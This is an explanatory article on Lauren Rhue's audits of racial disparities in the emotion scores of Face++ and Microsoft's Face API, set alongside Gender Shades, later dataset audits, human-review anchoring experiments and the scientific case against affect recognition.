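# Lauren Rhue's audits of emotion-recognition software and the critique of commercial facial analysis

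## What did facial analysis services sell, and what did Gender Shades find?

Facial analysis software assigns attributes such as gender, age or emotion to a face in a photograph, whereas face recognition identifies whose face it is. From the mid-2010s, Microsoft, the Chinese company Face++ and others sold facial analysis over the internet to any developer. Their services included emotion recognition, which scores a face for emotions such as anger, contempt and happiness. In 2018 Lauren Rhue, an information systems researcher, reported that two of these services scored Black basketball players as angrier or more contemptuous than white players. Her study was an outside audit, a test by someone who does not work for the vendor and sees only the product's inputs and outputs. Earlier that year, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research had published *Gender Shades*,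 an audit of how often such services got people's gender wrong. It also relied only on inputs and outputs, but it was not wholly an outside audit because Gebru's employer was one of the three vendors tested.

Both audits measured a disparity, a systematic difference between groups in scores or error rates. The AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, has made the more basic argument that nobody should infer emotion from faces in important decisions. This objection concerns validity, which is whether a score measures what its seller claims, and it requires different evidence.

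### From photograph to scores

Customers use these services through an API, an interface that lets their own program send an image to the vendor and get scores back. In Microsoft's sample code for its Face API, the developer supplies an access key, the web address of a picture and a list of the attributes wanted, among them age, gender, smile, glasses and emotion. The service marks each face it finds with a rectangle and returns a record for it. According to Microsoft's *FaceAttributes interface*, the reference page for that record, age is a number of years, gender is either "male" or "female", and smile is a number from 0 to 1. Emotion is a set of confidence scores, also from 0 to 1, one for each label on a fixed list.

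Microsoft's list had eight labels: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. A demonstration on Microsoft's *Cognitive Services* page, archived in June 2017, shows the scores for a picture of four people. Three of them got 0.9999 or more for happiness. The fourth got 0.959 for happiness, 0.022 for neutral, 0.009 for sadness, 0.006 for disgust and almost nothing for the rest. Each person's eight scores add up to one, so a bored or concentrating face must still be scored as some mixture of these labels, even though boredom and concentration are not among them.

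Other vendors used different lists of emotions. Kyriakou, Kleanthous and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion-based Stereotypes in Image Analysis Services*, compared Microsoft's output with Amazon's and Google's. Amazon's service returned seven emotions, including "confused" and "calm" but not contempt. Google's rated only joy, sorrow, anger and surprise, in words such as "likely" and "very unlikely". The researchers gave all three services the same portraits of people with neutral expressions, from a set that psychologists had made under controlled conditions. Microsoft's service scored one Black woman 0.57 for sadness and 0.43 for neutral. Amazon's scored one white man 63 out of 100 for anger, while Microsoft's scored him 0.988 for neutral. These examples show how much an emotion score may depend on the vendor, but they are too few to establish anything about race.

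The early marketing did not mention this uncertainty. Microsoft announced its emotion tool in November 2015 with a post titled *Happy? Sad? Angry?*, which described "eight core emotional states" that software could recognise from "universal facial expressions that reflect those feelings". The company suggested that marketers might use it to gauge reactions to a store display, a movie or food. In documentation for the trial version, quoted in the trade publication eWeek's *Microsoft Machine Learning Advances to Sensing Emotions*, Microsoft stated that the emotions "are communicated cross-culturally and universally via the same basic facial expressions". By 2018 Microsoft had softened the wording on its website to say that the emotions "are understood to be cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions", as quoted in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett,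 Adolphs and colleagues, 2019).

Barrett and colleagues quoted the passage as an example of a common belief that they thought the evidence did not support. Their review found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions of anger vary a good deal across cultures, across situations, and even between people in the same situation. They also found that a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion. Microsoft adopted much the same view in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, the post explaining why it was giving up general-purpose emotion scores. Amazon was still selling emotion labels in May 2026, though it warned customers on its *Emotion* reference page that a prediction "is not a determination of the person's internal emotional state".

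Face++ sold emotion recognition in the same bundle as age, gender, smile intensity and a beauty score, and its *Face Attributes* page listed customer analysis and targeted advertising as uses. Microsoft at first offered emotion recognition separately, then added it to the Face API call that already returned age and gender, because some customers wanted age and emotion together. Buyers therefore received a person's age and emotions, such as contempt, in one response and in much the same format.

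### Identification, gender and emotion

The shared format hides large differences between the tasks. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that face recognition is only one of several facial analysis tasks, and that lawmakers should consider the others too.

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* (2019) for the Face API describes two forms of face recognition. Verification checks whether two images show the same person, and identification compares one face with everyone on a stored list. Both tasks have a right answer, and a mistake can attach the wrong name to a face, which may lead to a false accusation if the police are using the system. People could still object to a system that never made a mistake, because it would be a better tool for mass surveillance.

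Gender classification software labels a person's gender without identifying the person. Critics can count its errors if the correct labels are known, and they can also question whether software should sort people into two genders by appearance at all.

Buolamwini described companies as attempting inferences about emotion "even if there isn't underlying scientific evidence to support the inference". If a face does not reliably show what someone feels, there is no correct reading of it, and equal scores for every group would not fix that. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* does not address this problem, because its account of accuracy and error covers only facial recognition. A footnote excludes the prediction of attributes, including gender and age, and the limitations of those predictions.

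### A new set of faces

Buolamwini and Gebru chose gender classification, where they could count errors. They first needed a fair set of faces, because existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned people. In IJB-A, a US government set designed for geographic diversity, 79.6% of the 500 subjects had lighter skin and only 4.4% (22 people) were darker-skinned women. A service could have misclassified all 22 and still scored 95.6%. In Adience, a set made for testing gender and age classification, 86.2% of the subjects had lighter skin. The US standards institute, NIST, had found in 2015 that nine algorithms did worse on women's faces than on men's, by 1.8% to 12.5%. But it had used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

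Buolamwini and Gebru assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament, with 661 from Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa and 609 from Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures whose photographs governments post online under permissive licences, and these countries ranked high for the share of women in their parliaments, with Rwanda first in the world. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

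Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead of race because people who share a racial category can look very different, and because racial categories vary between countries and over time. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from lightest to darkest and which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. A board-certified surgical dermatologist assigned the definitive types. Buolamwini and Gebru then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly because judgments made from a photograph can easily be off by one type. They acknowledged that the scale is coarse at the dark end, because three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white, which leaves few for the rest of the world.

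In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Google had no public gender classifier at the time. They included Face++ because earlier work had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to do better on their own populations. The portraits were an easy test because the sitters were cooperative, faced the camera, and were either smiling or neutral.

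### The error rates

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women.

| Vendor | Overall accuracy | Error: darker-skinned women | Error: darker-skinned men | Error: lighter-skinned women | Error: lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's service misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in three and about one lighter-skinned man in 300. Face++ differed slightly, as it was most accurate for darker-skinned men.

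A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy would have had no inkling of this. An overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by the size of each group. For Microsoft the sum is 0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0, which comes to an error rate of 6.3%. Darker-skinned women contribute 4.4 of those 6.3 points, but the total gives no hint of where they came from. The same groups in the proportions of IJB-A would have produced a still more flattering figure. (The sum also settles a point of terminology. Buolamwini and Gebru label their accuracy measure "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of a system's "female" verdicts that are correct. Their figures only add up if they are the share of each group that the service labelled correctly.)

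Splitting the results only by skin type or only by gender would also have been misleading. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker faces overall, but the rate was 0.7% for darker-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Gender Shades therefore emphasizes "intersectional" groups, defined by both skin type and gender.

The gap in error rates remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately. They did this to check whether photo quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and varied less in pose. South Africa's 437 portraits were of comparable resolution, were the most consistent in pose and lighting, and covered the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and nobody else in that parliament. The zero error rates for lighter-skinned people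 deserve some caution because they are based on only 91 people, about 27 of them women. The high error rates for darker-skinned women are based on about 154 faces and are much harder to attribute to chance or bad photography.

It is less clear why the services failed, because no vendor had disclosed its training data and an audit of inputs and outputs does not show how a model works internally. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might not be the only cause, and that darker skin might be associated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training images. Customers could do little about the failures, because they could not adjust the cut-off at which each vendor's software switched from "female" to "male", and only IBM reported how confident its software was in its answer.

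### What counted as an error

Gender Shades needed ground truth, an independent record of the right answers, to count errors. Every portrait in the benchmark had a gender label, and a service's answer counted as an error if it differed from the label. Three annotators, including the two authors, assigned the labels from each politician's name, gendered title, prefix such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

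Buolamwini and Gebru themselves called the view of gender behind their labels reductionist and noted that it leaves out transgender identities. The labels allowed only two values, because the services did, and they recorded how observers perceived the parliamentarians, who were not asked their gender. The vendors had never explained whether their products were meant to detect gender identity or biological sex.

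The objection is weak as a challenge to the numbers. For labeling errors to explain Microsoft's result, the annotators, who had names and titles in front of them, would have had to mislabel some 56 of about 270 darker-skinned women while making no such mistake that showed up among about 385 lighter-skinned men. The objection is stronger against the product, because a service that matched every label in the benchmark would still be guessing gender from looks and would have no correct answer for someone who is neither a man nor a woman. Gender Shades measured how unevenly the services performed the task as the vendors had defined it, but did not test the definition itself.

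Independent evidence of emotion is hard to find. A politician's title is evidence of gender that doesn't depend on the photograph, but parliamentary websites don't record what the politician felt when it was taken. Microsoft trained its emotion model on other people's judgements of faces. According to the project page, *Emotion Recognition for MS Cognitive Services*, more than ten crowd workers labelled each training image, and the model learned from the distribution of their labels. A score of 0.6 for anger is therefore closer to a prediction of how strangers would label a face than to a measurement of what the person felt. If the crowd workers tend to see anger more readily in some faces than in others, the training data will reflect that tendency.

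Microsoft and Face++, two of the three vendors in Gender Shades, were also the two whose emotion scores Rhue tested later that year, according to Kyriakou and colleagues.

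## What did Rhue test, and what did she find?

Lauren Rhue teaches at the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business and studies how technology affects the economy and society. In late 2018 she posted a working paper on the emotion scores that Face++ and Microsoft's Face API gave to professional basketball players.

Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, found that both services assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. She had in mind employers that ran facial analysis on videos of job applicants answering set questions, and companies that were developing software to scan crowds for threats, with anger and doubt among the warning signs. A higher anger score could count against a person in either setting.

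### Four hundred portraits

Rhue wrote in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, that she used 400 photographs of National Basketball Association (NBA) players from the 2016–17 season. She chose players because they are similar in age, gender, clothing and athleticism, and because they look at the camera in their professional portraits. These similarities made it unlikely that age or pose would explain any difference in scores between Black and white players.

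But the players had different expressions, and a smile should raise a happiness score and lower an anger score. If white players smiled more than Black players, even a service that treated every face alike would rate the white players happier on average. Rhue therefore had to separate the effect of smiling from any effect of race.

### Matching players by their smiles

She did this with coarsened exact matching, a statistical method that Iacus, King and Porro (2012), in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*, describe as a way to make two groups comparable before comparing them. For the basketball portraits, it works as follows:

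1. Replace each player's exact smile score with a broad band, such as 0 to 20 or 20 to 40. This is the "coarsening".
2. Sort the players into these bands.
3. Discard any band that holds only Black players or only white players, because it offers no comparison.
4. Go back to the original scores of the remaining players and compare the emotion scores of the two groups, weighting the players so that both groups have the same mix of smiles.

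Each Black player counts once, and each white player counts (W ÷ B) × (b ÷ w) times, where B and W are the numbers of Black and white players left after step 3, and b and w are the numbers in that white player's band.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 30 Black and 30 white players smile widely, with average anger scores of 2 and 1. Another 90 Black and 10 white players do not smile, and their averages are 20 and 10. Black players score twice as high as white players whether or not they smile. But the overall averages are 15.5 and 3.25, a ratio of nearly five to one, because a larger share of the Black players are unsmiling. The formula counts each smiling white player as one-third of a player and each unsmiling one as three. This raises the white average to 7.75 and brings the ratio back to two to one.

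Wide bands may group a half-smile with a grin, so that a real difference in smiling survives the matching. Narrower bands reduce this risk but leave many players without a counterpart, which is a problem with only 400 portraits. Matching also doesn't account for features that the researcher left out. According to Iacus and colleagues, a causal conclusion requires assuming that once the groups match on the chosen variables, nothing else that affects the outcome differs systematically between them. Smiling is the only matching variable that Rhue names in her abstract.

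### The scores

Rhue illustrated the Face++ result with two smiling players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave them nearly the same smile score, 48.7 out of 100 for Collison and 48.1 for Hayward. But it scored Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry.

Microsoft's service scored both men as happy. Rhue wrote in The Conversation that it rated Collison less happy than Hayward, but in the same sentence she gave their scores as 98 and 93 percent "respectively", which would make Collison the happier. The figures are probably in the wrong order. Collison also got a small score for contempt, and Hayward got none.

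Across all the portraits, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. These ratios appear to predate the matching of players with similar expressions. Rhue reported that the average scores of the matched Black and white players were much closer, though still noticeably different. The ratios also don't show how large the scores were. For example, average contempt scores of 0.03 and 0.01 differ threefold, as do 0.3 and 0.1, but a customer would be far more likely to act on the larger scores.

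Face++ scored Black players as angrier at every level of smiling. Microsoft's service scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this gap disappeared as their smiles widened.

The Conversation article is inconsistent about this. Near the start, Rhue wrote that both services gave Black players more negative scores "no matter how much they smiled", but according to her abstract, that is true only of Face++. Further down, she linked Microsoft's gap to ambiguous expressions, although she called the emotion anger instead of contempt. The abstract is the better guide, and Rhue gave the same account when her university interviewed her for the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Is Race a Factor in Facial Recognition Tech?* (2022).

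The vendors' lists of emotions explain part of the contrast between anger and contempt. *Benchmarking Commercial Emotion-Detection Systems using Realistic Distortions of Facial Image Datasets*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, lists the labels of five commercial services. Face++ had no label for contempt, so it could not have shown the gap that Rhue found on Microsoft's service. Microsoft offered both labels, so its list does not explain why its gap was in contempt.

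### Which smile score?

Both vendors sold a smile score separately from their emotion scores. Rhue used Face++'s smile score to compare Collison and Hayward. She doesn't specify in her abstract or article which score she used to match players for the Microsoft results, and the choice affects what those results mean.

Microsoft's smile score may have largely duplicated its happiness score. In a sample Face API response reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, both are 0.939. One response is weak evidence, but if the two scores usually agreed, arithmetic would largely explain why Microsoft's gap in contempt scores disappeared at stronger smiles. Its eight emotion scores add up to one, so a player with 0.95 for happiness has only 0.05 left for the other seven. Any gap in contempt has to shrink as happiness approaches one, even if the software's tendency to rate Black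 faces as contemptuous stays the same. This would not explain the gap at weaker smiles.

This cannot fully explain the Face++ results. Its smile scores for Collison and Hayward were within a point of each other, but their happiness scores were 20 points apart, so the two scores were clearly measuring different things.

Taking the smile score from the product under test creates another problem. If the software underrated Black players' smiles, a Black player would actually be smiling more than a white player with the same score, so matching players by score would understate the disparity. Overrating their smiles would have the opposite effect. Smile ratings from people who had not seen the software's scores would help rule out both possibilities.

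### No record of what the players felt

Rhue found a disparity in scores, but she could not calculate error rates as Buolamwini and Gebru had, because nobody recorded what the players felt when they were photographed. The data can't rule out that Collison was annoyed and that Face++ scored him correctly.

Rhue (2019) herself drew a similar distinction a year later in *Beauty's in the AI of the Beholder*, between objective measures such as age, which have a true value that does not depend on the observer, and subjective ones such as beauty. She argued that bias is hard to assess in a subjective measure because the "truth" depends on whose opinions went into the data. She counted emotion among the subjective domains that vendors were expanding into.

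Even so, the disparity is a good reason to be suspicious of the Face++ scores. If the scores were accurate, Black players must have felt about twice as angry as white players when they posed for the same kind of publicity photograph, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

A more plausible defence of the software is that the two groups posed differently. Two men with equal smile scores can still look quite different around the brows and eyes, which the score may not capture. If more of the Black players chose a stern look for the camera, the services may have detected a real difference in expression. They would still have been wrong to label it anger or contempt, but the error would be treating a pose as a feeling rather than treating Black faces differently from white ones.

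Kyriakou and colleagues had better evidence on this point. Some of the people in their standard portraits had posed angry, happy or fearful expressions, so they knew what each face was meant to show, though not what the person felt. Microsoft's service gave the angry faces of Black men an average anger score of 0.417, against 0.175 for white men. Amazon's service gave averages of 57.7 out of 100 for Black men and 39.1 for white men.

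Differences in posing probably do not explain the software's higher anger scores for Black men, because American crowd workers recognised anger in 67% of the angry portraits in each group. The researchers accepted only workers who met an accuracy threshold, which may have hidden some human bias. But all of these men were trying to look angry, so the software was less accurate on white men when judged against the intended expression. A service that finds anger more readily in Black faces will detect real anger in them more often, but will also see anger more often where there is none. A comparison of average scores cannot distinguish the correct detections from the false ones.

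Kyriakou and colleagues found no meaningful racial difference on Microsoft's service for neutral faces, the closest thing in their study to Rhue's ambiguous expressions. This doesn't fit well with her result, although a deliberately blank face is not the same as a half-smile. They also found no meaningful difference for happy faces, which agrees with her findings.

The anger scores were also unreliable for reasons unrelated to race. Yang and colleagues gave five services 122 portraits of people posing as angry, nearly all of them European or Moroccan. Face++ and Microsoft each scored anger highest in only 48.4% of these portraits, though both recognised every happy face.

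Lighting is another possible explanation. The same lamp and camera settings can record less detail in darker skin, and software might classify shadows around the brow as a frown. Face++ advertised that its software adapts to various lighting conditions, but Yang and colleagues found that commercial services varied in how well they handled distorted images, including changes in brightness. Buolamwini and Gebru had checked whether photo quality explained their results by analyzing the South African photos alone. Rhue mentions no comparable check in her abstract or her article. Professional portraits are unlikely to differ greatly in quality, but dark and light faces may still not be equally well exposed.

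A cleaner test would change a person's apparent race and keep the expression fixed. Rhue's colleague Siva Viswanathan and his co-authors have done this for judgements of pain, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *Facial Recognition Flaws and Deepfake Solutions* (2025). They generated images that altered the apparent race or age but kept the facial movements used in a standard pain score. White patients got higher pain ratings than Black patients in otherwise identical images. Applying this design to anger scores would show whether race alone changes them.

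Rhue's sample also limits how far her results extend, because all the players were men in one profession and she compared only two racial groups. Her results may not hold for women. Kyriakou and colleagues found that Amazon's service gave smiling Black women higher anger scores than smiling white women (2.3 against 0.8 out of 100), but found no such difference among smiling men. These scores were very low, but Rhue could not have found this gap because she studied only men.

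### Amazon's service and the FairFace audit

Rhue later extended her work to Amazon. According to The Star's *US professor wants to expose the hidden bias in AI*, she audited emotion recognition in Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Microsoft's service, and described the racial disparities as "really stark". That description does not indicate how large Amazon's gap was or which emotion it involved.

*The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency* (Rhue, 2024) is mainly a study of how people respond to emotion scores, but it also compares three commercial services on two sets of images. These are probably the same three services, though Rhue does not name them in the abstract. She found their scores highly inconsistent with one another and took this as a reason to doubt emotion recognition more generally. The inconsistency is also a reason not to generalise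 from one vendor to another. Kyriakou and colleagues, for example, found no racial differences on Google's service.

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, criticised Rhue's audit for its "small test dataset and binary race labels". They used FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs that annotators had sorted into seven groups by apparent race. Instead of commercial services, they tested two research models, each trained on a large public collection of labelled faces. (Their abstract mentions three models, but the results cover two.)

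After running the models on FairFace, they sampled up to 50 images for each combination of apparent race and predicted emotion, 2,650 in all. They then looked at each image and recorded whether the person was smiling or had a neutral face. This gave them a partial ground truth that Rhue lacked, because an "angry" label on a smiling face is wrong about the expression, whatever the person felt.

The table shows how many of the people whom the models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted were in fact smiling or neutral.

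| Apparent race | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

The difference from the white group was statistically significant for every other group in the table on neutral faces, and for all but Latinos on smiling faces. Middle Eastern faces did not differ significantly from white faces on smiles, but 51.4% of their negative labels were on neutral faces.

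Khan and Stinson concluded that the models were more likely to give people who were not white a negative label even when they were smiling. Their figures do not quite establish this, because they measured the share of negative labels that went to smiling people rather than the share of smiling people who got a negative label.

The share of negative labels that fall on smiling faces can differ between groups even when a model treats the groups identically. For example, a model might give a negative label to 10% of smiling faces and 80% of frowning faces, whatever the person's race. In a group of 50 smiling and 50 frowning people, it would give 45 negative labels, 5 of them (11%) to smiling faces. In a group of 80 smiling and 20 frowning people, it would give 24 negative labels, 8 of them (33%) to smiling faces. Most people in FairFace are smiling, so differences in how often each group smiles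 could account for some of the gap.

The results support the complaint about using only two race labels. Among faces labeled negative, a slightly larger share of the Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian faces were smiling than of the Black faces, a pattern that a comparison of Black and white players cannot detect. But the audit tested research models rather than the products Rhue tested, so it neither confirms nor refutes her numbers.

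Khan and Stinson also looked for a cause in the training images. They sampled 761 pictures from the two collections, partly to see whether the human annotators had labelled dark-skinned people more negatively. Only 4% showed people with the darkest skin, too few to tell.

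## Can biased emotion scores be corrected, or should they not be used?

A company that learns its emotion scores are harsher on Black faces can retrain the software on better data, have a person review each score, or stop using the scores. The first two make sense only if a corrected score would be worth having, and the AI Now Institute rejects that idea for important decisions.

### Balancing the training data

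If dark-skinned people are scarce in the training images, the obvious remedy is to add more images of them. Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023) simulated this in *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*. For one racial group at a time, they varied the number of training images from none to twice as many as each other group had, keeping the other groups equal in size and retraining the model at each step.

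One of their measures was the F1 score for the chosen group, which falls both when a model misses an emotion and when it detects one that isn't there. Another was demographic parity. For each emotion, they calculated how often the model gave that label to each race and divided the lowest rate by the highest, then averaged these ratios across all the emotions. A value of 1 means that the model gave each emotion label to every race equally often.

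Racially balancing the training data improved some results in tests on a small collection of photographs of children posing set emotions. As the number of pictures of a chosen group rose to match the others, the group's F1 score rose by 27.2 percentage points on average, and demographic parity rose by 15.7 points. Part of the gain may have come from extra data rather than from balance, because each simulation started with no pictures of the chosen group and adding them made the dataset larger. A stricter measure, which compares both correct detections and false alarms across races, did not improve consistently.

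The benefit disappeared in AffectNet, a much larger and more varied collection of faces from the internet. Fan and colleagues estimated that 67.3% of its training faces were European-American and 7.4% African-American. With 3,500 images for each of the other groups, the chosen group's F1 score stayed around 55% regardless of its share of the training images, and the fairness measures stayed flat or drifted down. One weakness of the test is that the researchers had to use software to guess race, because AffectNet does not record it, and they noticed that the software made more mistakes on Middle Eastern and Indian faces.

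They also suspected the labels. Only 12 people labelled AffectNet's emotions, and most images got a label from just one of them. On a subset that two people labelled, agreement ranged from 50.8% for neutral faces to 79.6% for happy ones. If an annotator tends to see anger in Black faces, adding more Black faces with that annotator's labels will strengthen the same tendency in the model. It is unknown whether AffectNet's annotators had this tendency.

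Khan and Stinson found another problem that racial balance would not fix. Collections such as AffectNet are supposed to show natural expressions, but they judged that 46.5% of their AffectNet sample was posed, as was 35.3% of their sample from RAF-DB, a similar collection. Their signs of posing included a smile without raised cheeks, a recognisable actor in a scene, and a plain studio background. These percentages do not describe the full collections, because happy faces dominate both and Khan and Stinson sampled each emotion equally. Still, a model trained on many posed pictures partly learns how people act out anger.

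Someone also has to notice that the data are skewed. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) ran three online experiments with 769 people in total, using a prototype that recognised facial expressions. In one version, all the happy training faces were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. Most participants noticed no bias, according to Penn State's account of the study, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. They judged the system by its performance and became suspicious when it misread Black faces and did well on white ones. The third experiment recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to see a problem, mainly when the unhappy faces were all Black.

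These were ordinary users, and engineers who inspect data professionally may do better. But a vendor that advertises its diverse data may gain unearned trust. *Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity among the training images or the people who labelled them were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. The AffectNet simulations suggest that a balanced collection does not guarantee fair results.

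### Asking a person to check the score

Employers that use video screening software often leave the final decision to a recruiter, who sees the software's score first. This encourages anchoring, the tendency to keep one's judgement close to a number seen beforehand. In *Beauty is in the AI of the Beholder*, Rhue (2019) tested whether biased scores would bias the people meant to check them.

Rhue used press photographs of 26 contestants in the 2018 Miss America pageant, all smiling and wearing similar makeup, and classified their skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged either each woman's beauty or her age, with or without first seeing the Face++ score. Another group judging age saw both the score and the software's average error. Each photograph got five ratings in each of these five conditions, for 130 ratings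 per condition.

Face++ gave the women an average beauty score of 80.1 out of 100. Raters who had not seen the software's scores gave an average of 70.5, and those who had seen them gave 73.9. Seeing the scores moved the raters' average just over a third of the way towards the software's. The typical gap between a rater's score and the software's also shrank, from 13.8 points to 10.0.

Seeing the scores had a different effect depending on the contestant's skin. Among raters who had not seen them, each step towards darker skin went with a beauty rating 0.6 points lower, which was not statistically significant. Among those who had, each step went with a rating 3.2 points lower, and the change between the two groups was significant at the 5% level. Rhue concluded that the software's bias was "contagious". Her averages and slopes imply the following beauty scores at the two ends of the scale:

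| | Lightest skin (type I) | Darkest skin (type VI) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had not seen the software's score | 72 | 69 |
| Face++ | 84 | 75 |
| Raters who had seen it | 81 | 65 |

Anchoring explains the first column well, but not the second. Face++ rated the darkest-skinned women higher than the unaided raters did, so raters who moved towards its scores should have become more generous, but they became harsher. Perhaps they accepted a high score more readily for a lighter-skinned woman, or perhaps a straight line fits the data badly for the darkest skin tones. With 26 faces, it is hard to know. The experiment is good evidence that the scores influenced people, but weaker evidence that people simply adopted the software's bias.

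The evidence that Face++ was biased is also weak. Its beauty scores fell by 1.7 points with each step towards darker skin, but the p-value was 0.076, so a slope at least that steep would turn up about 8 times in 100 if skin type made no difference. Its age estimates rose by 1.5 years per step, with a p-value of 0.096. Rhue also did not establish that the unaided raters were unbiased, because the margin of error around their slope is wide enough to include a bias as large as the software's.

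Rhue's regressions showed no significant anchoring for age. She suggested that people may ignore the software when they can judge well themselves, since Face++ was wrong by 9.6 years on average and the unaided raters by 8.0. But in her summary figures, the average gap between the raters' guesses and the software's fell from 6.3 years to 3.9 when they saw its estimate, and the raters' average error rose from 8.0 years to 9.0. The contrast she drew between beauty and age is therefore less certain than she concluded.

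Telling people about the software's average error did not clearly help either. Rhue reported that it reduced the raters' own errors by 2.4 years, but in the model behind that figure, the benefit shrank by 0.22 years for every year of error in the software. At Face++'s average error of 9.6 years, the improvement is only about 0.3 years. A simpler version of the model gave about the same estimate, which was not statistically significant.

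Emotion is a harder problem, because without ground truth there is no error rate to give the reviewer. In her later paper, published online in 2023 and in print in 2024, Rhue instead gave people measures of the software's fairness and had them label emotions in the same images she used to compare the three commercial services. She looked for mismatches between expression and label, and tested whether people who saw both the software's scores and the fairness information could avoid repeating the software's mistakes.

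To correct a disparity without ignoring the software, reviewers have to discount the inflated scores more than the others. Suppose a reviewer's final rating is (1 − w) × their own judgement + w × the software's score, where w is the weight they give the software. If their own judgement treats two groups alike but the software rates one group 20 points angrier, the final ratings will differ by w × 20 points. With a weight of 0.36, as in the beauty experiment, the gap is about 7 points. Distrusting all the scores equally might halve the weight and therefore the gap, but the gap would disappear only if the reviewer ignored the software.

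Rhue found no evidence that people did this. The effect of the fairness information varied by emotion, and there was some evidence that it increased people's own mismatches. Anchoring was weaker when the emotion was easy to recognise. This makes biased scores less of a concern for broad smiles, but an employer is more likely to want help with ambiguous faces, where Microsoft's service had shown a racial gap in its contempt scores.

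Rhue was more hopeful about human review in 2022, when a Baltimore Sun profile republished by The Star reported that she favoured combining AI tools with human intervention in every situation to mitigate bias. Her later results do not rule this out, because they concern individuals judging faces one at a time. A company could also intervene by testing a product on different groups before buying it, or by hiding emotion scores from recruiters. But having a human make the final decision is a poor safeguard if that person has just seen a biased score.

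### The case for a ban

In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) went beyond biased scores to criticize affect recognition, the term they used for software claimed to detect personality, inner feelings, mental health or "worker engagement" from a face. They argued that these claims lacked robust scientific support, and that linking them to hiring, insurance, education or policing was dangerous.

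On the science, Whittaker and colleagues mainly criticised the theory of Paul Ekman, the psychologist whose work underlies much of the field. Ekman held that emotions fall into a few basic categories, such as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and that people everywhere show them in the same visible ways. This theory suits software because it supplies a short list of labels and a reason to expect a recognisable facial expression for each. Whittaker and colleagues argued that culture and context matter much more than Ekman had allowed, and that AI researchers had treated a disputed theory as fact. They overstated the point in their summary by calling the basis of affect recognition "debunked pseudoscience". In the body of the report, they more carefully described its foundations as controversial among psychologists.

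The 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues strengthened this criticism by testing the supposed link between faces and emotions in three ways. For anger, the tests were whether angry people usually scowl (reliability), whether people scowl mainly when they are angry rather than when they are concentrating or have a headache (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations (generalisability). The reviewers found that the evidence fell short on all three.

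A scowl predicts anger better than chance, but it can still be a bad basis for judging one person. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 job applicants are angry during an interview, and that 30% of the angry applicants and 10% of the others scowl. Then 15 angry applicants and 95 who are not angry will scowl. A scowling applicant is nearly three times as likely to be angry as the average applicant, but software that labels every scowl as anger will be wrong about 95 of the 110 people who scowl. It would make these mistakes even if it detected scowls perfectly on faces of every race.

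Whittaker and colleagues also compared affect recognition to physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from facial features. Physiognomy became a tool of scientific racism in the nineteenth century and lost favour after its association with Nazi race science. The comparison fits anger scores less well than it fits software that supposedly reads personality. Physiognomists inferred lasting traits from the shape of a face, while emotion recognition is supposed to infer a passing state from its movements. But if a service gives a Black man a higher anger score than a white man with the same expression, it is responding to something other than the expression, and the comparison fits much better. Rhue's basketball audit raised this possibility but did not prove it.

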